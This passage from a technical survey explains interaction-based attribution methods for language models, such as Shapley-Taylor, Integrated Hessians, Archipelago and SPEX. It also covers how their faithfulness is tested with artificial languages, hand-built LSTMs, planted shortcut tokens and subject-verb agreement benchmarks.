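Changing only the pronoun gives more direct evidence of its influence. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, counted how often a model translated both the "he" and the "she" version of a sentence with the right gender. Three English-to-Italian models did this for 6%, 30% and 38% of pairs, although they got 43% to 61% of individual sentences right on the standard test. A model that always followed the stereotype would get half of the paired sentences right but would never get both sentences in a pair right.

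Models trained specifically for translation have since improved. In *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, the best of them, TowerPlus, got 64% to 87% of pairs right, depending on the language. It still had a strong masculine default, choosing the masculine form in about nine cases out of ten when "they" replaced "he" or "she".

The same study then switched off the attention heads that attended most to the pronoun, and tested only pairs the model had translated correctly. In TowerInstruct, switching off 4 of 1,024 heads changed 74% of feminine Italian forms to masculine, but only 10% of masculine forms to feminine. Forms that went against the job's stereotype generally changed more often than forms that agreed with it. When the stereotype or the masculine default favoured the right form, the model could translate correctly without using the pronoun, so a correct translation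 in those cases is weak evidence that the model used it.

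## Can credit be given to combinations of words?

A separate score for each word cannot show whether "many" and "people" duplicate each other or need each other. An interaction score can, because it belongs to the pair. It compares what two words do together with what each does alone:

I(a, b) = v(a and b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(neither)

As before, v is the model's output when only the named words are present. The interaction equals a word's leave-one-out score minus its score when kept alone. This difference was −4 for redundant cues, 4 for joint cues and 0 for additive ones.

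The interaction between two cues depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose the logit difference between "have" and "has" starts at zero and each cue adds 2 to it. The interaction is then zero on the logit scale. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of "have" is 0.50 with neither cue, 0.88 with one and 0.98 with both, so the interaction on the probability scale is 0.98 − 0.88 − 0.88 + 0.50 = −0.28. The cues look redundant on this scale only because a probability cannot rise above 1.

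### Averaging over the other words

In a longer sentence, the interaction of two words can change with the words around them. For example, the earlier model outputs 4 if a is present with at least one of b and c, and 0 otherwise. If a is absent, b and c have no effect, alone or together, but if a is present, either is enough to produce the 4, so they are redundant. An index for the pair b and c has to combine these two results.

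| Pair | Third word absent | Third word present | Shapley interaction index | Shapley-Taylor index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8/3 |
| a and c | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8/3 |
| b and c | 0 | −4 | −2 | −4/3 |

Both indices average over random orders of the words. The Shapley interaction index places the pair in the order as a single unit and computes the interaction in the presence of the words before it. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) proposed in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, orders the words individually and computes the interaction in the presence of only the words that come before both members of the pair. This gives more weight to contexts with few words.

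The indices also differ in whether their scores are guaranteed to add up to the output. The Shapley-Taylor index has this guarantee. It gives each word its effect when it is the only word present, which is zero here, and the three pairs add up to the output of 4. The Shapley interaction index does not, as *Faith-Shap* (2022) points out, and its pairs add up to 2. Subtracting half of each word's interactions from its Shapley value, and counting the rest as its separate effect, restores the total. But this gives every word a separate effect of 2/3, although no word has any effect alone.

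The Shapley interaction index, by contrast, has a direct interpretation. Its score of −2 for b and c means that the Shapley value of b is 2 lower when c is always present than when c is always absent.

Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise this index for how it handles majority rules. If any two of three cues are enough to produce an output of 4, the index gives every pair zero, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives every pair 4/3. The zero comes from averaging the pair's interaction when the third cue is absent, which is 4, with its interaction when the third cue is present, which is −4. Both indices can therefore hide a change in how two cues work together.

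### Gradients and groups

Integrated Hessians, from *Explaining Explanations* by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), apply integrated gradients twice. The integrated gradients score of word i is itself a function of the input, so one can ask how much word j contributed to that score. For two different words this gives

Γ(i, j) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

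The second derivative measures how fast the effect of one input changes as another input changes. A word's own term, Γ(i, i), is its integrated gradients score minus its interactions with all other words. All the terms add up to the change in output from the baseline.

This total still doesn't determine how to divide a joint effect. For f = 4ab, with both cues fully present and a baseline of zero, Γ(a, a), Γ(a, b), Γ(b, a) and Γ(b, b) each equal 1. Γ(a, a) and Γ(b, b) therefore give half of the output to the words separately, although neither word has any effect without the other.

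Another problem arises in networks that use ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. These networks are made up of straight pieces, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation before computing the scores, without retraining the network.

They used the method to compare two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a small transformer, classified the sentence as positive with 98% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified it as negative with 98% confidence. Its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad", and it had apparently not learned the negation.

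*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces Archipelago, which finds interactions and scores them in separate steps. To find them, it computes the squared interaction of every pair of words twice, once with all other words present and once with them replaced by the baseline, and averages the two. It then merges pairs that share a word into larger groups. A group's score is the model's output with only that group present, minus its output on the baseline.

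Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 3 on their own, and by 4 together. Their interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = 2, which is positive because their effects partly overlap. The Shapley-Taylor index would give this positive score, and Tsang and colleagues object that readers would expect two negative words to get a negative one. Archipelago gives the pair −4 because it measures the effect of the whole group. The positive score is still correct as a measure of how far the pair's effect departs from the sum of the words' separate effects.

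The next table shows these methods applied to the two-cue models. For Integrated Hessians, the models are 4 · min(a + b, 1), 4ab and 2a + 2b, and the score combines Γ(a, b) and Γ(b, a). The last row shows group ablation, which removes both words and records the drop in output.

| Method | Redundant | Joint | Additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor | −4 | 4 | 0 |
| Integrated Hessians | −1.4 | 2 | 0 |
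| Archipelago | 4 | 4 | separate scores of 2 and 2 |
| Group ablation | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Archipelago detects that redundant and joint cues interact but gives both pairs the same score. Group ablation doesn't distinguish any of the three models.

### Tests on artificial languages

Jumelet and Zuidema tested which methods find the combinations that a network uses. They trained small LSTMs, with one layer and 20 hidden units, to tell well-formed strings of an artificial language from strings with one corrupted symbol. The networks classified every training and test string correctly. They argue that a network without errors must rely on the rules of the language, so symbols linked by a rule should interact strongly. Small transformers gave similar results.

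Their measure is the average relative rank. For each symbol, they rank its interactions with the other symbols by score and record the position of the partner that the rule links it to. The relative rank is 1 if this partner has the highest score and 0 if it has the lowest. Random scores would give an average rank of about 0.5.

In the simplest language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is well-formed and "cabcb" is not. With a zero embedding as the baseline, the Shapley-Taylor index scored 0.83 and Archipelago 0.30. With baselines drawn from well-formed strings, both Shapley indices, group ablation and Integrated Hessians reached 1.00, but Archipelago fell to 0.24. With baselines drawn from corrupted strings, Archipelago reached 1.00 and Integrated Hessians fell to 0.31.

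The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". The linked symbols are the opening and closing brackets of each pair. The table gives the average relative rank for four of the baselines. The sampled replacements come from well-formed strings and are chosen either to fit the remaining brackets or without regard to them.

| Method | Zero embedding | Other type of bracket | Sampled independently | Sampled to fit |
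|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | | |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | | |

The Shapley interaction index is barely better than chance with a zero embedding as the baseline, but it is perfect on the same network when the baseline replaces each round bracket with a square one and vice versa.

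This replacement works so well for the interaction formula because matching brackets always get the highest interaction score. Suppose the output is 1 for a well-formed string and 0 otherwise, and all other brackets stay in place. Changing one bracket of a matching pair breaks the string, but changing both repairs it, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Changing two brackets from different pairs leaves both pairs broken, so the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

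However, choosing this baseline requires knowing the rule. For number agreement, the equivalent baseline would switch singular and plural, since "dog barks" is as acceptable as "dogs bark" but changing only one word breaks the agreement. Most other relations in English have no such simple switch. Sampling replacements that fit the remaining symbols came close without using the rule, but was feasible only because the language is small enough to generate its strings.

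Jumelet and Zuidema's results show that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians do not reliably find the correct interactions when the right baseline is unknown. Their conclusion that both methods consistently fail is too strong, because both reached a perfect rank on the simpler language with one of the baselines.

### From brackets to English

They then moved to RoBERTa-base, a 2019 transformer fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows which interactions this model uses, so they instead used the grammatical links that an automatic parser assigned to each sentence, and checked whether each word interacted strongly with the word it depends on. They limited sentences to 14 tokens so that they could compute both Shapley indices exactly.

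| Method | Zero embedding | Padding token | Words sampled separately | Words sampled together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | | |

The best result was 0.757, from group ablation with the padding token, which models use to fill unused positions. For both Shapley indices, the zero embedding was the worst baseline on brackets but the best on English.

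A method that is faithful on a small, controlled task may not be faithful on natural language or in a large model, which Jumelet and Zuidema call the attribution generalisation problem. Their experiment cannot show whether the methods missed the interactions in RoBERTa or RoBERTa relies less on these grammatical links than expected. The ranks also correlated only weakly (0.14) with RoBERTa's acceptability judgements, so the links that the methods did find explain little of how it judged the sentences.

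### Syntax and idioms in BERT and GPT-2

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, used interactions to study how models combine words. They took Wikipedia sentences of up to 50 tokens and measured how pairs of words interact when BERT or GPT-2 predicts another word. Although they call their measure a Shapley-Taylor index, it uses a single context, in which all other words are present. They compute the interaction for every word in the vocabulary at once and reduce the resulting list to its length:

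‖v(all) − v(without a) − v(without b) + v(without both)‖ / ‖v(all)‖

Distance had the largest effect on interactions. In both models, they were weaker the further the two words were from each other and from the predicted word. To study syntax, Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs at the same distances. They counted the grammatical links on the path between the two words, for instance one link between a verb and its subject. Wherever they found a significant correlation, words with fewer links between them interacted more. The correlations were stronger in BERT, especially for words far apart in the sentence.

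Singhvi and colleagues also looked at multiword expressions such as "break a leg", whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words. In BERT, words in the same expression interacted more than other words at the same distance, most clearly when the predicted word was nearby. In GPT-2, the effect appeared only at larger distances. They suggest that BERT combines words more hierarchically than GPT-2.

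The measure limits what one can conclude from this. A length has no sign, so redundant words and words that only matter together get the same kind of score. "Break" and "leg" could interact because the idiom needs both, or because either word is enough to recall it in context. The outputs are also probabilities, so two cues can interact on that scale even if their effects on the logits add up, as in the example of "have" and "has". Because there is no foil, the score also includes changes in the prediction that are unrelated to grammar.

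### Building the parse into the method

SyntaxShap (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses grammatical structure to calculate its scores. It still gives one score per word, but it averages the word's contribution over only some of the possible word groups. A parser arranges the sentence as a tree, with the main word at the top and its dependents on the levels below. The method allows a group if it contains all the words above some level and any selection of words from that level.

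In "The dogs near the cat", a parser might put "dogs" at the top of the tree, "The" and "near" on the next level, then "cat", and finally "the". To score "cat", SyntaxShap adds it to five groups: the empty group, "dogs", "The dogs", "dogs near" and "The dogs near". An ordinary Shapley value would use 16 groups. To score "dogs", SyntaxShap uses only the empty group.

The credit each word gets therefore depends on the tree. Suppose "dogs" and "near" add 4 to an output only when both are present. "Dogs" gets zero because the method never adds it to a group that contains "near". "Near" gets 4 in two of its three groups, an average of 8/3. If either word is enough to add the 4, "dogs" gets 4 and "near" gets 4/3. The credits total 8/3 in the first case and 16/3 in the second, instead of 4, because the method does not satisfy efficiency.

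This makes SyntaxShap unsuitable for finding out whether a model uses syntax. The parse determines which joint effects count towards which word, so scores that follow the grammar may only reflect the parser. Amara and colleagues report that keeping the words SyntaxShap scored highest preserved Mistral 7B's predictions better than keeping the words chosen by several standard methods. On GPT-2, ordinary sampled Shapley values did better. They also warn that parser errors affect the results, and recommend the method only for English sentences without complicated grammar. A useful control would be to repeat the test with a wrong tree of the same shape. If the scores predict the model's behaviour equally well, the improvement doesn't come from the grammar.

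### Interactions in long texts

Like exact Shapley values, exact interaction indices require the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of n words. Even listing the possible combinations becomes impractical, because 100 words form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and over 75 million groups of five. Until recently, interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) raised this limit to about 1,000 with *SPEX*, which assumes that only a few interactions matter. It hides many different selections of words and writes the output as a sum of coefficients, one for each group:

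F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), with the sum running over all sets S of words that remain

With only two words, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of its interaction. SPEX avoids computing this sum by using an error-correcting code from telecommunications to choose which words to hide. This choice makes each important group produce a recognisable pattern of changes in the output, and a decoding algorithm then recovers the groups from these patterns.

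In "Her acting never fails to impress", single-word methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, while SPEX identified them as a combination. On long inputs with words hidden at random, its interactions predicted the model's output up to 20% better than single-word scores did. For a question about a 128-sentence text, the strongest three-way interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences human annotators had marked as necessary.

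*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison with annotators because the annotators marked a single set of evidence without grouping it into combinations. *SPEX* measures agreement by counting how many members of each interaction are in that set, so an interaction between two marked sentences gets the maximum score even if the model used them separately.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for an input of 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs roughly a tenth as many. It hides random selections of words, trains a set of decision trees to predict the model's output based on which words remain, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the trees' predictions without losing accuracy. The explanations were 15% to 25% more faithful than those of a linear model of single words.

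Decision trees suit the task because they find large groups by building on smaller ones. In 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, Butler and colleagues found that when a group had one of the largest coefficients, more than 80% of the groups made by leaving out one member did too. They call such interactions hierarchical, but the smaller groups may have no effect of their own. If two cues have an effect of 4 together and none separately, the coefficients are 1 for the pair and −1 for each single cue. To find out whether a smaller group has its own effect, one has to convert the coefficients into another index, using formulas given in *ProxySPEX*.

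ProxySPEX's successor, ProxySHAP, from *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* by Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), computes the trees' interactions exactly and much faster. It can then estimate a correction for what the trees missed. Across 54 data sets of text, images, tables and graphs, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. The correction helps mainly when the input has fewer than 30 features. For longer texts, Thies and colleagues recommend it for groups of k words among n only if the number of runs is far above nᵏ⁻¹, which is 10,000 for groups of three among 100 words. They could check estimates against a full calculation over all subsets only for inputs of up to 25 features, so the evidence for long texts is more indirect.

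Another option is to start from a single-word method that takes little compute. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) measures how one word's AttnLRP score in Gemma 3 depends on the presence of another. In a medical prompt, "pulmonary" scored higher when "embolism" was present, but "embolism" would have scored higher without "pulmonary". The interactions defined above can't represent this difference because they are the same for both words of a pair.

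### Reading interactions among three or more words

The interaction formula extends to three words by subtracting everything that the single words and pairs explain:

I(a, b, c) = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none)

The sign of the result is hard to interpret. The table shows three models that output 4 when all three cues are present and 0 when none is.

| Rule | Each word | Each pair | All three |
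|---|---|---|---|
| All three are needed | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Any two are enough | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Any one is enough | 4 | −4 | 4 |

Three joint cues and three redundant cues both have a three-way interaction of 4. In the redundant model, the pair terms subtract too much, and the three-way term adds it back. Readers can therefore interpret a three-way interaction only together with the terms for its pairs and single words.

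The same applies to larger groups. Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the runaway trolley heads away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini still gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a negative four-way interaction between "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", and Kang and colleagues suspect that these words recalled the original problem. The negative sign fits this explanation, because four words that lower the output only when they appear together give a negative four-way term. Four redundant words that each lower it would give a positive one.

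For three chosen words, the eight outputs are easier to understand than the scores. "Any two are enough" describes the middle row more clearly than three scores of 4 and one of −8. With more words, one option is to use "or" terms as well as "and" terms, as Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. An "or" term applies if at least one of its words is present, so the bottom row needs only a single 4 instead of seven numbers. In their tests, the largest 3% to 5% of such terms closely reproduced a model's output for all subsets of words.

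These terms can change with details of the prompt that should not matter. Qin and colleagues asked a model which of four animals does not lay eggs, then changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the surrounding template. The interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. In their tests of open models, most of the important interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two, even when the answer stayed the same. Interactions among many words were the least stable.

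Part of this instability comes from the formula. A four-way interaction adds and subtracts 16 outputs, so small changes in each can add up to a large change in the result. Someone who finds an interaction among several words should therefore repeat the runs with a slightly different prompt before treating the interaction as a property of the model.

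## How can one check that the credit was divided correctly?

Scores that stay the same when someone rewords the prompt can still be wrong. They can be plausible, meaning they match what people expect, without being faithful to what the model computes. If a model picks the right verb form only because a nearby noun happens to be plural, a faithful explanation will look implausible to a linguist.

Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness, because people can mark the expected words in advance. Sarpong and Commey list several non-equivalent measures of faithfulness. Two common ones are comprehensiveness, the drop in the prediction when one removes the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency, the drop when one keeps only those words. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency near zero.

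One can't use comprehensiveness or sufficiency to check how a method divides credit between overlapping cues. Suppose two cues together produce an output of 4, and an explanation gives each of them 2. If the cues are redundant, removing one doesn't change the output, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst result. Keeping only one doesn't change the output either, so sufficiency is 0, the best result. If the cues are joint, both measures are 4, which is the best result for comprehensiveness and the worst for sufficiency. Testing both cues at once gives a perfect result in either model, but the result would be the same if the explanation gave them 3 and 1.

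*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness more strictly. Scores must predict the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. For most models, the second condition rules out changes that leave fragments such as "The near the cat". Scores are therefore faithful only for particular changes. For example, leave-one-out scores exactly predict the effect of removing one word, but they may be useless for predicting the effect of removing two.

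### Comparing scores with grammar

Arras and colleagues built a plausibility test from about 29,000 Wikipedia sentences. Each sentence has one to four attractors between the subject and the verb, and an automatic parser identified the subject. They explained the logit difference between the two verb forms for six models, using only sentences where the model chose the right form. The table shows how often the subject had one of the two highest scores.

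| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | | | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| LRP | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
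| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP, which gives attention weights a share of the credit, does much better than ALTI-Logit on both Llama models but worse on both GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the architectures have similar components. One possible factor appears in their examples for Llama-3.2-1B, where ALTI-Logit gave high scores to both the subject and the special token that opens the text. If this is typical, the special token often takes one of the top two places. Whatever the cause, a method's success on one model family is weak evidence that it will work on another.

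BERT's figures are not directly comparable with those of the other models. Arras and colleagues attribute its lower results to a tokenizer that produces longer inputs, but BERT also reads the whole sentence, while the other models read only the part before the verb. The median input has 28 tokens for BERT and 8 or 9 for the others, so BERT's inputs contain more tokens besides the subject that could receive credit.

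Two of the other measures, the mean reciprocal rank and the share of positive credit that goes to the subject, mostly gave similar rankings within each family. The fourth measure was based on the expectation that the subject should get a positive score and every other word a zero or negative one. Gradient times input did best, with 0.50 to 0.61, while random scores reach 0.50. All the other methods did worse than random. Arras and colleagues conclude that the expectation was wrong, because words other than the subject can legitimately support the correct verb.

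The subject can also be marked incorrectly. Ferrando and colleagues used the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even when it belonged to another verb. In "The guide says the keys to the cabinet ___", their rule would mark "guide" instead of "keys". They reported a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 for ALTI-Logit on GPT2-small, while Arras and colleagues found 0.81 on their own corrected data. Arras and colleagues attribute most of the method's apparent weakness to the marking error and describe its effect as huge.

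### Is the subject the only right answer?

Even with correct annotation, the best method (LRP on GPT2-XL) put only about 41% of its positive credit on the subject. The method may have misplaced the other 59%, or the model may have used other words. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases because it counts all credit outside the subject as misplaced.

In "These keys to the cabinet ___", both "these" and the subject, "keys", are plural. If the model uses only "keys", the subject should get all the credit for number. If either word is enough, the subject should get half under an equal split, and if the model uses only "these", the subject should get none. A method that always gives the subject all the credit would score perfectly in all three cases on a test that expects this, but it would be right only in the first. Leaving out such sentences, as Ferrando and colleagues did with "many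 people", makes the test fairer but also removes the overlapping cues.

The benchmark is still useful for finding serious failures. The six models choose the right verb in 92% to 97% of these sentences, despite the attractors, so they must get the grammatical number from somewhere. A method that finds the subject no more often than random scores do, like gradient times input on GPT2-small, has probably missed something. But there is no reason to prefer a method that gives the subject 41% over one that gives it 37%.

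*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) introduced an earlier benchmark that allowed more than one right answer. It sorted the nouns before a verb by whether they matched the verb's number. A method passed if its highest-scoring noun was a matching one when the model predicted the correct number, or a non-matching one when the model was wrong. The benchmark also covered the gender of pronouns.

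A prediction can rest on several relations at once. After "At the polling station people", the word "people" makes "vote" plural, but "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing". To isolate grammatical number, researchers have replaced the model's last layer with one trained to predict only "singular" or "plural", leaving the rest of the model unchanged. This serves the same purpose as comparing "vote" with "votes". However, the new layer may use the model's internal values differently from the original layer, so an explanation of its prediction may not apply to the original choice of verb.

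A correct prediction does not show which explanation is right. In one example, the text was "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", and the model correctly predicted a singular verb. The subject is "fact", but all three attribution methods gave the highest score to "recovery". The model may have relied on the wrong noun, which happened to be singular too, or the methods may have been wrong. All three use gradients, so they could share the same error.

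Ding and Koehn added two consistency tests of faithfulness. In one, they replaced nouns with others of the same gender, such as "nun" with "woman", and checked whether the scores stayed similar. In the other, they trained a smaller model to imitate the original and compared the two models' scores.

For an LSTM on artificial agreement sentences, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, passed the plausibility test in 95% of cases, compared with 30% for the ordinary gradient. But its scores were slightly less consistent when the nouns changed, with a correlation of 0.48, compared with 0.53 for the ordinary gradient, on sentences where the model predicted the correct grammatical number.

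Consistency is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. A method that always gave the second word the highest score would pass the noun test perfectly, because replacing the noun doesn't change the word positions. In the other test, the smaller model could rely on "these" where the original relied on "keys", in which case faithful scores should differ between the two models.

### Models whose rule is known

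One way to know the right answer for certain is to build the model by hand. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four small LSTMs so that each followed a known rule and solved its task perfectly. One decides whether a string has more a's than b's. Two others decide whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" with a "b" somewhere after it. The fourth predicts the next closing bracket.

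The letter-pair task combines joint and redundant cues. In "aacb", the answer is yes because "b" follows at least one "a". The "b" and an "a" are both required, but either "a" is enough, and the "c" is irrelevant. The first network for this task keeps running counts of letters and pairs. On it, leave-one-out and gradient times input gave neither "a" any credit, while integrated gradients gave credit to both.

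LRP gave no credit to the "a" even in "acb", where the "a" is essential. In this network, an "a" determines whether a later "b" counts, but only the "b" adds to the count that produces the output. In transformers, the same convention gives no credit to words that direct attention.

The other network gives the same answers but works as a finite-state machine, storing only its current state and the last letter. Gradient times input and LRP gave credit only to the last letter. Leave-one-out credited the irrelevant "c" in "aacb" because the zero baseline resets this network. Replacing "c" with zeros erases the a's before it, and a "b" alone does not satisfy the rule. The score correctly measures the effect of the replacement, but not the role of "c" in the rule.

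Hao also removed the highest-scoring letter from each of 100 strings, recomputed the scores, and repeated this until no pair remained. The table gives the average percentage of each string removed, where lower is better.

| Method | Network with counts | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
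| LRP | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Random scores | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients are nearly optimal on one network and nearly random on the other. The networks agree on every real string, but they can respond differently to the partly present letters on the path from the baseline.

The network that compares the numbers of a's and b's tests how attribution methods handle conflicting cues, since each "a" raises its count and each "b" lowers it. Whenever a string began with a stretch containing equal numbers of both, LRP gave every letter in that stretch a score of zero. Hao suspected that this happened because the count was zero at the end of the stretch. A memory of zero contributes nothing to the next step, so LRP passes no relevance back through it. Making the gates slightly less extreme reduced the share of test strings with this problem from 99.8% to 22%, and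 the network still classified every string correctly. Conflicting cues that cancel exactly can therefore receive no credit, depending on settings that don't affect the network's answers.

We know for certain what rule a hand-built network follows, but the network may not resemble trained ones. Hao's networks push many internal values to their limits, which makes gradients vanish. On the bracket network, every gradient method gave only zero scores. These failures show that the methods can go wrong, but not how often they do on a trained language model. Small networks trained on artificial languages, like those of Jumelet and Zuidema, are closer to real models, but we have to infer the rule they follow from their perfect accuracy.

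Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted known rules in otherwise ordinary text classifiers. They expanded datasets of film reviews and online comments by 20% with examples in which invented tokens determined the label. In one version, a single token was enough. In another, a token determined the label only if a second special token was also present, so the two were joint cues. In a third, the order of two tokens mattered.

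The resulting BERT and LSTM models classified at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens correctly, while models without this training classified 50% correctly. The trained models' accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point on average. Some popular versions of attribution methods did poorly even when the rules were simple, and a method that others had dismissed as too simple worked very well for BERT.

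For joint cues, however, the high accuracy does not prove that the model needed both tokens. Every text in the planted test set contained the complete rule, so a model that ignored the second special token would also have been right. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by adding single tokens to some training texts without changing the label. Testing the model on such texts would show whether this precaution worked. Their measures also check only whether the planted tokens rank at the top, so scores of 3.9 and 0.1 for the two tokens would count as much as 2 and 2.

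### Why agreement between methods is weak evidence

When nobody knows the model's rule, one can compare several attribution methods. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, argue cautiously that a result is more likely to be right if different approaches confirm it. This holds only if the methods do not make the same mistakes.

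Leave-one-out and gradient times input can both give zero to each of two redundant cues, so agreement between methods does not show that the credit was divided correctly. Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For example, leave-one-out scores differ from the scores obtained by keeping only one cue because the cues overlap.

Some methods also agree because they share a calculation. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) compared how methods ranked words for DistilBERT on five data sets, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Rankings from integrated gradients correlated at 0.39 to 0.55 with those from a version of SHAP built on integrated gradients, but at only 0.11 to 0.29 with those from LIME, which hides random words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Two versions of SHAP meant to approximate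 the same values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18.

Low correlations can also exaggerate the disagreement between methods, because they reflect how the methods order even the unimportant words. For one film review, the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but their average correlation was 0.01. Neely and colleagues further question whether a single ideal ranking exists. If two words contradict each other, for example, it is unclear which should come first.

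Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens looked for linguistic patterns behind such disagreements. They applied six methods to DistilBERT on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The methods often found the same phrase but credited different words in it. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens took 1,963 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", that four of the methods had all picked out. The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and in 899 of those, gradient times input selected the determiner.

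Comparing phrases instead of words seemed to improve agreement between methods. On a scale from 0.5 (no overlap) to 1 (full overlap), agreement averaged 0.61 for words and 0.69 for phrases. Kamp and colleagues compared these figures with chance levels of 0.54 and 0.57, which assume that each method selects four words. But their selection rule chose more than four on average for every method. When they shuffled each method's own scores instead, chance agreement averaged about 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The observed agreement is about 0.03 above these levels in both cases, so phrases have no clear advantage.

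Treating a phrase as a unit can also hide the division of credit that matters. A single score for "these dogs", for example, cannot show whether the model used the determiner, the noun or both.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients agreed with other methods no more than with shuffled scores, and Kamp and colleagues suspect that these two methods are less faithful. But both beat the shuffled scores under a different rule for selecting words, so the evidence against them depends partly on which rule is used.

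### Biases towards positions and words

In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested whether attribution methods give higher scores to certain positions or words when there is nothing to learn. They trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, using ten random seeds for each data set. As expected, the models performed at chance level. For each method, the researchers recorded the position and identity of the highest-scoring token, then measured how far the results were from an even spread, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the largest possible difference).

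| Tokens in the sequences | Position bias: BERT | Position bias: ModernBERT | Word bias: BERT | Word bias: ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Different punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Averaged over six methods, ModernBERT generally had less position bias and more word bias than BERT. The plain gradient had the strongest position bias in BERT, at 0.39 to 0.53, compared with 0.11 to 0.37 for the other methods. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency were close to zero for every method, so they did not reveal this difference.

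A model trained on random labels has nothing useful to learn, but its output may still depend more on some positions than others. A faithful method should then give those positions more credit, so an even spread is not necessarily correct. Differences between methods on the same model are better evidence that some of the bias comes from the methods, although methods that measure different things could differ without any being wrong.

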